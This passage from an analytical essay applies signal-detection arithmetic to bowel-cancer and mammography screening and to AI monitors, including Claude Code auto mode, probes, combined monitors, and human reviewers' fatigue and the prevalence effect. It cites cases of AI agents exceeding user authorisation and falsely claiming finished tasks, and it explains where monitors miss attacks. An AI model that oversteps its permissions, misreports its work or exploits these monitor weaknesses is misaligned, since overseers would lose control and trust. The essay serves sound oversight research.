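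They then tested the score on later Nottingham patients. Per 100,000 tests, it reduced colonoscopies by 20%, from 23,406 to 18,681, and missed 9 more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the patients used to build the model, the reduction was only 5%.

*External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model* (Tamm, Shine and colleagues, 2025) tested COLOFIT on 51,477 patients in Oxford. With its cut-off set to find as many cancers as FIT at 10, COLOFIT reduced referrals by 8%. The result varied between periods, from a 23% reduction to a 2% increase, as GPs began to test patients with more worrying symptoms. Cancer was also 1.5 times as common as the score predicted. A cut-off chosen in one period didn't always suit the next. In the second half of 2022, the previous period's cut-off would have reduced referrals by 29%, but it would have missed two cancers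 that FIT caught, out of 104.

The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.924 to 0.940 in Oxford. Under the bell-curve assumption, this means d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.2. If the improvement were the same all along the curve, positive tests should have fallen by about a quarter at the same recall, but they fell by 8%. Much of the improvement seems to be among the patients with the highest scores, whom doctors would refer anyway. Near the current cut-off, Tamm and colleagues found no clear difference in net benefit between COLOFIT and FIT.

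Thomas and colleagues used simulated patients based on the Nottingham data to compare using the new score with changing the cut-off. The table shows results per million patients with symptoms. "Urgently" means through the fast referral route for suspected cancer. Patients whose cancers this route misses still get a diagnosis, on average three months later.

| | FIT at 10 (current) | COLOFIT at 0.64% | FIT at 40 | COLOFIT at 3% |
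|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals | 202,428 | 189,923 | 99,778 | 93,373 |
| Cancers diagnosed urgently | 10,557 | 10,584 | 9,106 | 9,176 |
| Change in QALYs | – | −45 | −410 | −507 |
| Change in net benefit | – | +£5.7m | +£53m | +£54m |

With similar cancer detection, COLOFIT gains £5.7 million and avoids 12,505 referrals. Raising the FIT cut-off from 10 to 40 gains about nine times as much, but delays 1,451 more cancer diagnoses. Switching to COLOFIT after raising the cut-off adds only about £1 million, because half the referrals are already gone and a better score has fewer unnecessary ones left to remove. The uncertainty around that £1 million easily includes zero.

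### Why the cut-off matters more in this model

The extra patients referred at a cut-off of 10 rather than 40 have a 1.4% chance of cancer. In the model, one delayed diagnosis causes a loss of about 0.28 QALYs, valued at about £5,700. Referring one of these patients therefore has an expected health benefit worth about £80 and costs about £585.

By the same arithmetic, a referral is worth its cost only when the risk of cancer is above roughly 585 ÷ 5,700, or 10%. Net benefit in the model does peak at a COLOFIT risk of 10%, or a FIT reading of 500. The current cut-off corresponds to a risk of 0.64%, about a sixteenth of the model's optimum, so there is a great deal to gain from retuning it, as there was for the company that flagged 10% of its actions. However, nobody has validated COLOFIT at risks above 3%, so its performance near the optimum is uncertain.

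The new score is also a modest improvement. With a perfect score, only the 12,000 or so patients who have cancer would be referred. On the same costs, that would be worth roughly £120 million more than FIT at 10, over twice the gain from raising the cut-off to 40. COLOFIT achieves about 5% of the perfect score's gain. Because COLOFIT's gain comes almost entirely from avoided referrals, a small extra cost can cancel it. In Nottingham, 91% of patients already had a recent blood count. If every patient needed a new one, COLOFIT would do slightly worse than FIT at the current cut-off.

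FIT itself was a much larger improvement in discrimination, since symptoms alone predict bowel cancer poorly. *Quantitative faecal immunochemical tests to guide colorectal cancer pathway referral* (Harnan, Navega Biz and colleagues, 2025) compared FIT strategies with the care patients previously received. Most strategies gained £200 to £350 per patient, whatever the cut-off. That would be £200 million to £350 million per million patients, several times what Thomas and colleagues found for a higher cut-off. Harnan and colleagues couldn't reliably identify the best cut-off, because the results were so similar and the inputs so uncertain.

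### What else a colonoscopy finds

Thomas and colleagues' main results all count only cancer. Patients with symptoms may instead have adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer, or inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic conditions that do more damage when treated late. Doctors often find these too when a patient is referred for suspected cancer. When Thomas and colleagues added them to the model, both changes became harmful. The table gives the change in net benefit per patient, compared with FIT at 10.

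| What the model includes | Raise the FIT cut-off to 40 | Switch to COLOFIT at 0.64% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only | +£53 | +£5 |
| Cancer only, with longer delays and faster growth | +£25 | +£3 |
| Cancer and adenomas | −£73 | −£15 |
| Cancer, adenomas and inflammatory bowel disease | −£490 | −£251 |

With the other conditions included, the best policy in the model is to refer everyone, and each increase in the cut-off worsens the result. The cut-off still has more effect than the score, but in the opposite direction. A health service could lose far more by adjusting its cut-off using the cancer-only model than by adopting a slightly worse score.

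Counting only cancer undervalues a referral, so the model sets the cut-off too high. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease whom doctors don't refer urgently wait an average of 1.34 years for a diagnosis, and the cost of treating them later cancels the savings from fewer referrals. COLOFIT does worse than FIT because it moves referrals away from younger patients, who lose most when doctors miss conditions like this.

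The reversed results are less certain than they look in the table. Nobody has tested how well COLOFIT finds adenomas or bowel disease, and Thomas and colleagues had limited data on how often patients have them. Referring everyone would also take five times as many referrals as the current cut-off. Still, the answer can reverse depending on what counts as a catch. Likewise, if a company's reviewers also find software faults or harmless agents with too much access, a threshold based only on attacks will be too high.

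This also helps explain why experts want a lower cut-off for screening while the cancer-only model gives a higher one for patients with symptoms. The screening model already includes the benefit of removing polyps. A cancer missed at screening may also go undiagnosed until it causes symptoms, which often takes much longer than three months.

People being screened and patients with symptoms compete for the same colonoscopies. Thomas and colleagues suggest that referring fewer patients with symptoms could free capacity for screening, and Crooks and colleagues make the same argument for COLOFIT. Whyte and Sun recommend comparing how often examinations find cancer in each group. If the screening cut-off is lowered from 120 to 80, about 2.3% of the additional people examined should have cancer, compared with 1.4% of patients with symptoms whose readings lie between 10 and 40. This favours screening,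 but the 2.3% depends on those four pilot cancers, so the difference is too uncertain to decide between the two uses.

### Who loses under the new score

Using COLOFIT instead of FIT leads to 27 more urgent cancer diagnoses per million patients, yet patients lose 45 QALYs overall. Bowel cancer is much more common in older people, so the score moves urgent diagnoses from patients under 50 to patients over 70. This lowers total QALYs because a patient under 50 loses between 0.6 and 0.85 QALYs from a delayed diagnosis, while a patient over 70 loses less than 0.2. The score also moves some urgent diagnoses from women to men.

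An example from Crooks and colleagues shows how this happens. Three women aged 30, 60 and 80 have normal blood counts and the same FIT reading of 40, four times the current cut-off. The COLOFIT score puts their risks at 0.3%, 1.5% and 2.7% respectively. A FIT cut-off of 10 would refer all three, but a COLOFIT cut-off of 0.64% would refer only the older two.

Even if these risks are correct, ranking patients by them can be the wrong way to decide whom to refer. As with the company's reviews, the value of a find matters as well as its likelihood. If patients over 70 are worth referring at a risk of 0.64%, the QALY figures imply a cut-off of about 0.2% or lower for patients under 50, so the 30-year-old would qualify. Thomas and colleagues found a smaller difference between age groups. In their cancer-only model, the best cut-off was above 3% for every group, though perhaps slightly lower for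 younger patients.

Thomas and colleagues recommend a plan to follow up younger patients whose score doesn't lead to a referral. Researchers are working on better prediction for this group, but so few young people have bowel cancer that a validated score is probably some years away. A company with a new monitor faces a similar risk if minor attacks are common and the most damaging ones are rare. The monitor could catch more attacks in total and still do less good, because most of the past cases used to train it are minor attacks.

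## How weak monitors are improved, and by how much

Adding a patient's age, sex and blood count to the stool test raised its d′ by about 0.2. Developers of AI monitors have reported larger gains from rechecking flagged actions more carefully, giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, and combining monitors. They often changed the threshold at the same time, so readers have to calculate how much discrimination improved.

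### A second, more careful stage

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a monitor decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this monitor, which runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. It first answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model rereads the material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. A blocked agent usually finds another way to do its task, so a false positive leads to a retry rather than a human review.

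Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. The 52 actions were not attacks in the sense used here, because the agent was trying to help.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Generated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
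| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but adds misses, which a higher threshold would also do. To separate the two effects, we can compute d′ for the overstepping actions under the bell-curve assumption:

first stage: d′ = z(0.934) − z(0.085) = 1.51 + 1.37 ≈ 2.9

both stages: d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.004) = 0.95 + 2.65 ≈ 3.6

Discrimination improved by about 0.7, while the threshold rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. If Anthropic had kept only the first stage and raised its threshold until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the monitor would have caught about 59% of overstepping actions instead of 83%. On the generated leaks, discrimination improved by nearly the same amount, from 3.5 to 4.2.

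The evidence for the 0.7 figure is thin. Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The first stage missed only three or four, and if its true miss rate were 2.4%, it would catch about 76% at the stricter setting. The assumed distribution of the scores matters even more. If scores for overstepping actions were twice as spread out as those for harmless ones, the first stage alone would catch 81%, and the second stage would add almost nothing.

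The 59% is also hypothetical because a monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to raise. Anthropic could have reached 0.4% by blocking a random 1 in 21 of the first stage's flags, but it would then have caught only about 4% of overstepping actions. A first stage with finely graded scores might have done much better without a second reading.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a set of proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

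### How much to pass to the second stage

When a second stage checks only what the first has flagged, their flag rates multiply. In auto mode, the first stage flagged 93.4% of overstepping actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage kept 89% of the overstepping actions it received and 4.7% of the harmless ones, so the two stages together flagged 83% of overstepping actions and 0.4% of harmless ones.

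*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, gives an example in which 5% of findings are real. The first stage has 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate, and the second has 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Adding the second stage raises the share of flagged findings that are real from 14% to 57%. This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The review warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and when they do, the second stage removes few false alarms.

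Auto mode comes close to that case because both stages use the same model and almost identical prompts, yet its second stage removed 95% of the false positives. Many of them probably came from the first stage's instruction to err towards blocking and its lack of reasoning, so the model could correct them on a second reading. The two stages' errors don't need to be fully independent, as long as the second stage can correct many of the first's.

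Suppose the company adds a stronger monitor, with d′ = 2, to its existing one, and the two monitors' errors are independent. The existing monitor filters which actions are passed to the stronger one, and people review the 10,000 that the stronger one scores highest.

| Share of actions the stronger monitor reads | Attacks among them | Attacks among the 10,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 23 |
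| 10% | 39 | 30 |
| 20% | 56 | 36 |
| 30% | 68 | 39 |
| 100% | 100 | 37 |

Having the stronger monitor read only the tenth of actions selected by the weak monitor gives most of the benefit of having it read them all. When it reads 30%, the two monitors together flag slightly more attacks than the stronger one alone, because the selection also uses the weak monitor's evidence. But the stronger monitor can't catch attacks that the weak one doesn't send it. When it reads 5%, it receives only 26 attacks, so even a perfect monitor could catch no more than 26.

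Staging also lets the company afford a more expensive monitor. If a catch is worth £5,000, running the stronger monitor on every action pays only if it costs less than about 14 pence per action. If it reads only the top tenth, it can cost up to about £1 per action read.

### Telling the monitor more

Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. If a monitor's input doesn't show whether the repository is private or public, neither a different threshold nor more reasoning can separate the two actions.

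Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of attacks that the monitor had missed, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public, whether it holds unsaved work, and what rules apply to its data. Apollo then tested the improved monitor on those attacks and on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Across the two sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

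On the unseen attacks, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. Anthropic cautions that the 7% figure doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were synthetic and designed to find weaknesses.

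The announcement doesn't give the false positive rates before and after the changes, so we can't fully separate the effect of better discrimination from that of a lower threshold. If the rate stayed at 0.4%, d′ rose by about 0.3. But lowering the threshold alone could have reduced misses by the same amount if false positives rose from 0.4% to about 0.9%. The lost catches are weak evidence that more than the threshold changed, since lowering a threshold keeps every earlier catch, but random variation between runs could also explain them.

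Giving a monitor more information doesn't always help. Anthropic's auto-mode monitor did worse on the overstepping actions when it could read the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. The monitor missed the fewest when it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

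Pramod and colleagues found large gains from showing a monitor the whole conversation instead of just the agent's latest message. With false positives limited to 10%, Gemma 4's recall rose from 78% to 94% on harmful tasks split into steps, and from 82% to 99.7% on planted instructions. Both versions of the monitor rated the agent's latest action. What the monitor rates also matters, and it can be changed in the prompt without extra compute. On planted instructions, rating the latest action gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.985, while rating the intent of the whole conversation did barely better than chance.

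Giving a monitor context takes more compute, because the monitor has to reread the conversation each time it grows. If it checks every message in a conversation of 30 equally long messages, it reads about 15 times as much text as a monitor that sees only the latest message. Storing the earlier computations can avoid much of this extra compute.

### Several monitors at once

Suppose the company has n monitors with the same d′ and the same spread of scores. Let ρ be the correlation between any two monitors' errors. ρ is high if the monitors tend to give high scores to the same harmless actions and low scores to the same attacks.

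If the company averages the scores, the gap between the average attack and the average harmless action stays at d′. The variance of the average, however, falls to

[n + n(n − 1)ρ] ÷ n² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives

combined d′ = d′ × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of d′/√ρ. The table shows the share of attacks flagged at a 1% budget when each monitor has d′ = 1.

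| Number of monitors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 46% | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 80% | 33% | 16% | 11% |
| No limit | 100% | 46% | 18% | 11% |

If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of those monitors can do better than two with independent errors. A company with two such correlated monitors would gain more by making their errors independent than by adding eight more of the same kind.

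How the company combines the scores also matters. If two independent monitors each output only yes or no, the company catches 15% of attacks at the same budget by flagging actions that get a yes from both, and 11% by flagging actions that get a yes from either. Averaging the monitors' scores catches 18%, because a very high score from one can then make up for a middling score from the other.

Averaging works less well when one monitor is much weaker. For two monitors with different d′, the best weighted sum has

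combined d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the company combined a monitor with d′ = 2 and its present one with d′ = 1, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ would be exactly 2, so the weaker monitor would add nothing. If their errors were independent, adding the weaker monitor would raise the share of attacks flagged from 37% to 46%.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives a real example with two monitors, a set of decision trees and a language model, that look for AI agents claiming to have finished tasks they hadn't. The monitors' scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each caught cases that the other missed. But when each flagged a tenth of cases, the decision trees caught 72% of the false claims and the language model only 13%, barely more than chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 2.2 for the decision trees and 0.2 for the language model.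 If the correlation between their errors is also about 0.41, averaging the two scores equally would give a d′ of about 1.4, which is worse than using the decision trees alone. The decision trees also took about a millisecond per case, compared with four seconds for the language model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a more useful pairing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their work at Anthropic on monitors that stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They paired a small language model with either an even smaller one or an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal signals that the monitored AI model already computes as it writes.

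With false positives held at 0.1%, the pair that included the probe missed the fewest harmful exchanges and did much better than either of its members alone. The pair of language models cost more to run and improved less, as the formula would predict, because their rankings of the test cases agreed more closely with each other than the small model's did with the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data itself, which inflates the results for every pair, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

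### AI and radiologists in the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested a combination of AI and human readers in Sweden's breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

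Recall was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the AI-supported readers discriminated better, with a d′ of about 3.0 compared with 2.8. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* cites earlier results from the trial in which AI support reduced the radiologists' workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

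The health benefit is less certain than the gain in recall. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The recall figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. So most of the rise in recall came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer appearing later.

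Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so roughly 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group had probably not been diagnosed by the end of the follow-up. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. If we counted all of them as misses, recall in the control group would be about 62%, so the trial may understate how much AI support improved detection.

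In Chan and colleagues' simulation, two radiologists performed much better than one. MASAI's control group already had two radiologists, so AI support improved on pooling human readers. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and the results don't show how much each function contributed.

### What stronger models and longer reasoning cost

The simplest way to improve a monitor is to run it on a larger model. Pramod and colleagues ran the same monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5. The monitor reads the whole conversation and rates the agent's latest action. The table gives recall with false positives limited to 10%.

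| Model size (parameters) | Recall, planted instructions | Recall, tasks split into steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 46% | 78% |
| 4 billion | 73% | 90% |
| 9 billion | 88% | 93% |
| 27 billion | 99.8% | 95% |

Under the bell-curve assumption, going from the smallest model to the largest raises d′ from about 1.2 to 4.2 on planted instructions, but only from 2.0 to 2.9 on split tasks. The largest model costs about 13 times as much to run as the smallest, since computing costs grow roughly in proportion to model size. A company whose monitor is as weak as the smallest model on planted instructions could gain a great deal by switching to the largest, although a gain in recall at 10% false positives doesn't guarantee a similar gain at 1%.

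Longer reasoning helped much less in the same benchmark. Pramod and colleagues asked the monitor to reason before giving its score, using four styles of prompt, and its outputs became 38 to 113 times as long. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.013 to 0.036 on Gemma 4 but fell by 0.004 to 0.024 on Qwen3.6 27B. Recall at a 10% false positive rate hardly changed. With the simplest prompt, it rose from 94.4% to 94.9% on Gemma 4 and from 96.0% to 96.1% on Qwen3.6.

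Reasoning seems to have helped auto mode much more, possibly because recall in the benchmark was already about 95%, which left little to gain at such a lenient limit, while auto mode used reasoning to cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. Auto mode also reasons only about the actions that its first stage flags. If reasoning makes a monitor write 80 times as much, using it on only 8.5% of actions reduces the extra writing to about 7 times what the monitor would write without reasoning.

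### Cheap probes

An activation probe can perform nearly as well as a language model while using a tiny fraction of the compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models at recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. Flash Lite is the smallest of the three models and Pro is the largest. The table gives the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, the miss rate on harmful ones, and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

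| Monitor | Short prompts: false positives, misses | d′ | Very long prompts: false positives, misses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 0.7%, 11.4% | 3.7 | 0.2%, 55.4% | 2.7 |
| Flash | 0.3%, 8.6% | 4.1 | 0.7%, 6.1% | 4.0 |
| Pro | 0.2%, 16.0% | 3.9 | 0.2%, 13.4% | 4.0 |
| Selected probe | 0.7%, 8.6% | 3.8 | 1.2%, 3.0% | 4.1 |

On long prompts, Pro missed more than twice as many harmful requests as Flash but raised less than a third as many false alarms. They had the same d′, so Pro in effect just had a higher threshold for flagging requests. Flash Lite discriminated much worse on long prompts than on short ones. The probe did about as well as the larger models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

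That result depends on the probe's design. A basic probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text around a request dilutes the signal. The selected probe, which uses the score of the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens (words or parts of words), missed 3%. Both probes take practically the same amount of compute to run.

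The false positive rates are much higher for harmless questions about computer security, which resemble requests for attacks. Flash flagged 14% of them, while Pro and the selected probe each flagged 6.7%. If such questions made up a tenth of the company's actions, false alarms on them would use between two thirds and all of its audit budget, depending on the monitor.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already proposed using probes as a first filter for language models. Kramár and colleagues trusted their probe when its score was very high or very low and sent only the cases in between to a language model. One combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the lower error rate.

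Cunningham and colleagues report a similar saving from monitors that Anthropic ran on real traffic. The table gives each system's compute relative to the oldest system's. The last column shows how often testers paid by Anthropic found a serious weakness.

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
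| One monitor that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and monitor combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Moving from one monitor to two stages cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient model accounted for a factor of 3, and the staging itself for about 1.8. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it read everything. Replacing it with a probe nearly eliminated that cost. The share of traffic sent to the second stage also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%. Together, these changes cut the total cost by another factor of 8.

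The last system probably discriminates better than the oldest one, since it refused less traffic and the testers found fewer weaknesses. Its advantage over the earlier two-stage system is doubtful, because it refused more traffic than that system did, and the testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries, compared with the 1.7 expected at the earlier system's rate.

Probes also have drawbacks. An organisation may need many of them to cover different kinds of harm, and *GateWatch* (2026) points out that the usual designs are expensive to run in large numbers and make it hard to explain why a probe raised a flag. A probe also needs access to the internal signals of the model it monitors. A company that rents its agents' model from another firm usually can't get those signals, so it would have to rely on that firm to run the probe or use a small language model as its first stage.

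## What the audits themselves catch

So far, the company's reviewers have recognised every attack they read. In practice, a flag stops nothing unless the person who reads it sees what is wrong, so

attacks stopped = attacks × recall × reviewer catch rate

Recall and the reviewers' catch rate multiply, so doubling the catch rate helps as much as doubling recall, which would require raising d′ from 1 to about 1.4. The catch rate also affects how many reviews are worth doing. Suppose a catch is worth 1,000 reviews and reviewers miss 30% of the attacks they read. Even with the best threshold for those reviewers, the monthly net benefit falls from the equivalent of 1,035 reviews to about 290. If they miss 86%, the best threshold is about 4.8, where the monitor flags roughly one action a month.

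A larger audit budget can lower the catch rate. With 20,000 reviews instead of 10,000, the monitor would flag about 15 attacks a month rather than 9. But if the extra reading reduced the catch rate by more than about 37%, the company would pay twice as much and stop fewer attacks. Hiring more reviewers reduces this risk because each person's workload stays the same.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

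When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published a test of the human approvals that auto mode's monitor replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

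The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the auto-mode monitor blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the monitor, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding human approval to the monitor would have helped even less than you would expect from the overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

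Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Suppose the company doubled its reviewers' workload, and they caught 17% of attacks in the first half of their reading and 5% in the second. If they read the flags in random order, they would catch 11% on average and stop 1.6 attacks a month, the same as before the increase. If they read the most suspicious flags first, they would stop 1.8.

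The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a professional auditor would catch. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and every request interrupted it. They were working in a test environment, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. An auditor reads flags as a job, expects some of them to be attacks and can look up the context. But the figure could also be too high, because the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a real attack may look routine, and people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

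The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to auditors, since they also read long runs of harmless material. But the early and late figures come from different testers, who may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its monitor does better than its users.

Its data on real use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. A company might therefore catch more by asking reviewers to judge whole tasks.

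Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Why people miss what is rare

Besides fatigue, the rarity of targets makes people miss more of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial images of luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

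Professionals at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of mammograms. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

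The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, so the radiologists needed more evidence to report a cancer in the clinic. Under the bell-curve assumption, the stricter threshold alone would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase would come from poorer discrimination in the clinic, where d′ was 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the session. This split is rough because it rests on 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, and because the clinic and the session differed in more than the share of cancers.

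In most experiments, the threshold accounts for nearly all of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 times the typical spread between individuals, while d′ showed no reliable change. Expertise made no clear difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

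Attacks make up 0.09% of the company's flags, and few of these experiments used targets that rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a closer case, a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

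Laboratory results may still overstate the problem for audits. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold moves further when people learn after every trial whether they were right, probably because they repeatedly see how rare targets are. Auditors seldom get such feedback. When people classify items one at a time without it, the threshold can move the other way, so that they count more things as targets. Judging a flagged action is more like that task than like searching a picture, although finding one bad step in a long record is also a kind of search.

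In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Asking reviewers to flag on weaker evidence wouldn't fix those lapses.

### Setting the reviewer's threshold

Suppose a reviewer works like another monitor, with a d′ of 3, and uses the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts. If half the flags were attacks, that threshold would be 1.5, and the reviewer would recognise 93% of the attacks. At the company, where about 1 flag in 1,080 is an attack, the threshold would be 3.83, and the same reviewer would recognise only 20%.

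The table applies this model to several ways of spending money. It assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's.

| | Attacks flagged a month | Share of flags that are attacks | Reviewer catch rate | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 9.2 | 1 in 1,080 | 20% | 1.9 |
| Twice as many reviews | 15 | 1 in 1,370 | 18% | 2.7 |
| Monitor with d′ = 1.5 | 20 | 1 in 490 | 29% | 5.9 |
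| All reviews in the high-risk group | 35 | 1 in 290 | 35% | 12 |
| Current system, reviewer's threshold corrected | 9.2 | 1 in 1,080 | 68% | 6.3 |

The prevalence effect makes extra audits less valuable and better selection more valuable. With twice as many reviews, 1.6 times as many attacks are flagged but only 1.4 times as many are stopped. The better monitor flags 2.2 times as many attacks as the current one and stops 3.1 times as many, because reviewers see attacks more often and are therefore more likely to recognise them.

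In the last row, the reviewer sends doubtful cases to a fuller check that costs as much as 20 reviews. If a catch is worth 1,000 reviews, the earlier slope rule puts the reviewer's threshold at 2.53. The company would check about 57 harmless actions a month. Its spending on checks would rise by the cost of about 1,200 reviews, and it would stop 4.4 more attacks, worth about 4,400 reviews. That is slightly more attacks than it would stop by improving the monitor to d′ = 1.5, and it can do this with the same monitor and the same number of reviews.

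Real reviewers probably shift their thresholds less than this model implies. People in the 2005 experiment still found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence, whereas the model reviewer would find about half. Correcting the threshold would therefore help less than the model predicts, and experiments suggest that moving it takes more than new instructions.

### Planted test cases

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and giving feedback on them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. People searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained targets, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained targets. They missed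 rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered people's thresholds without improving their discrimination.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which a burst also helped newly trained airport screeners. They were better at finding weapons in a set of bags that contained many, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where weapons were rare again. Chen and Howe note that d′ also rose in this case.

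Many countries require airports to use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately if they have spotted it. Airports use it for training and to monitor performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases directly improve detection by having students search for letters among similar shapes. In two of the experiments, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

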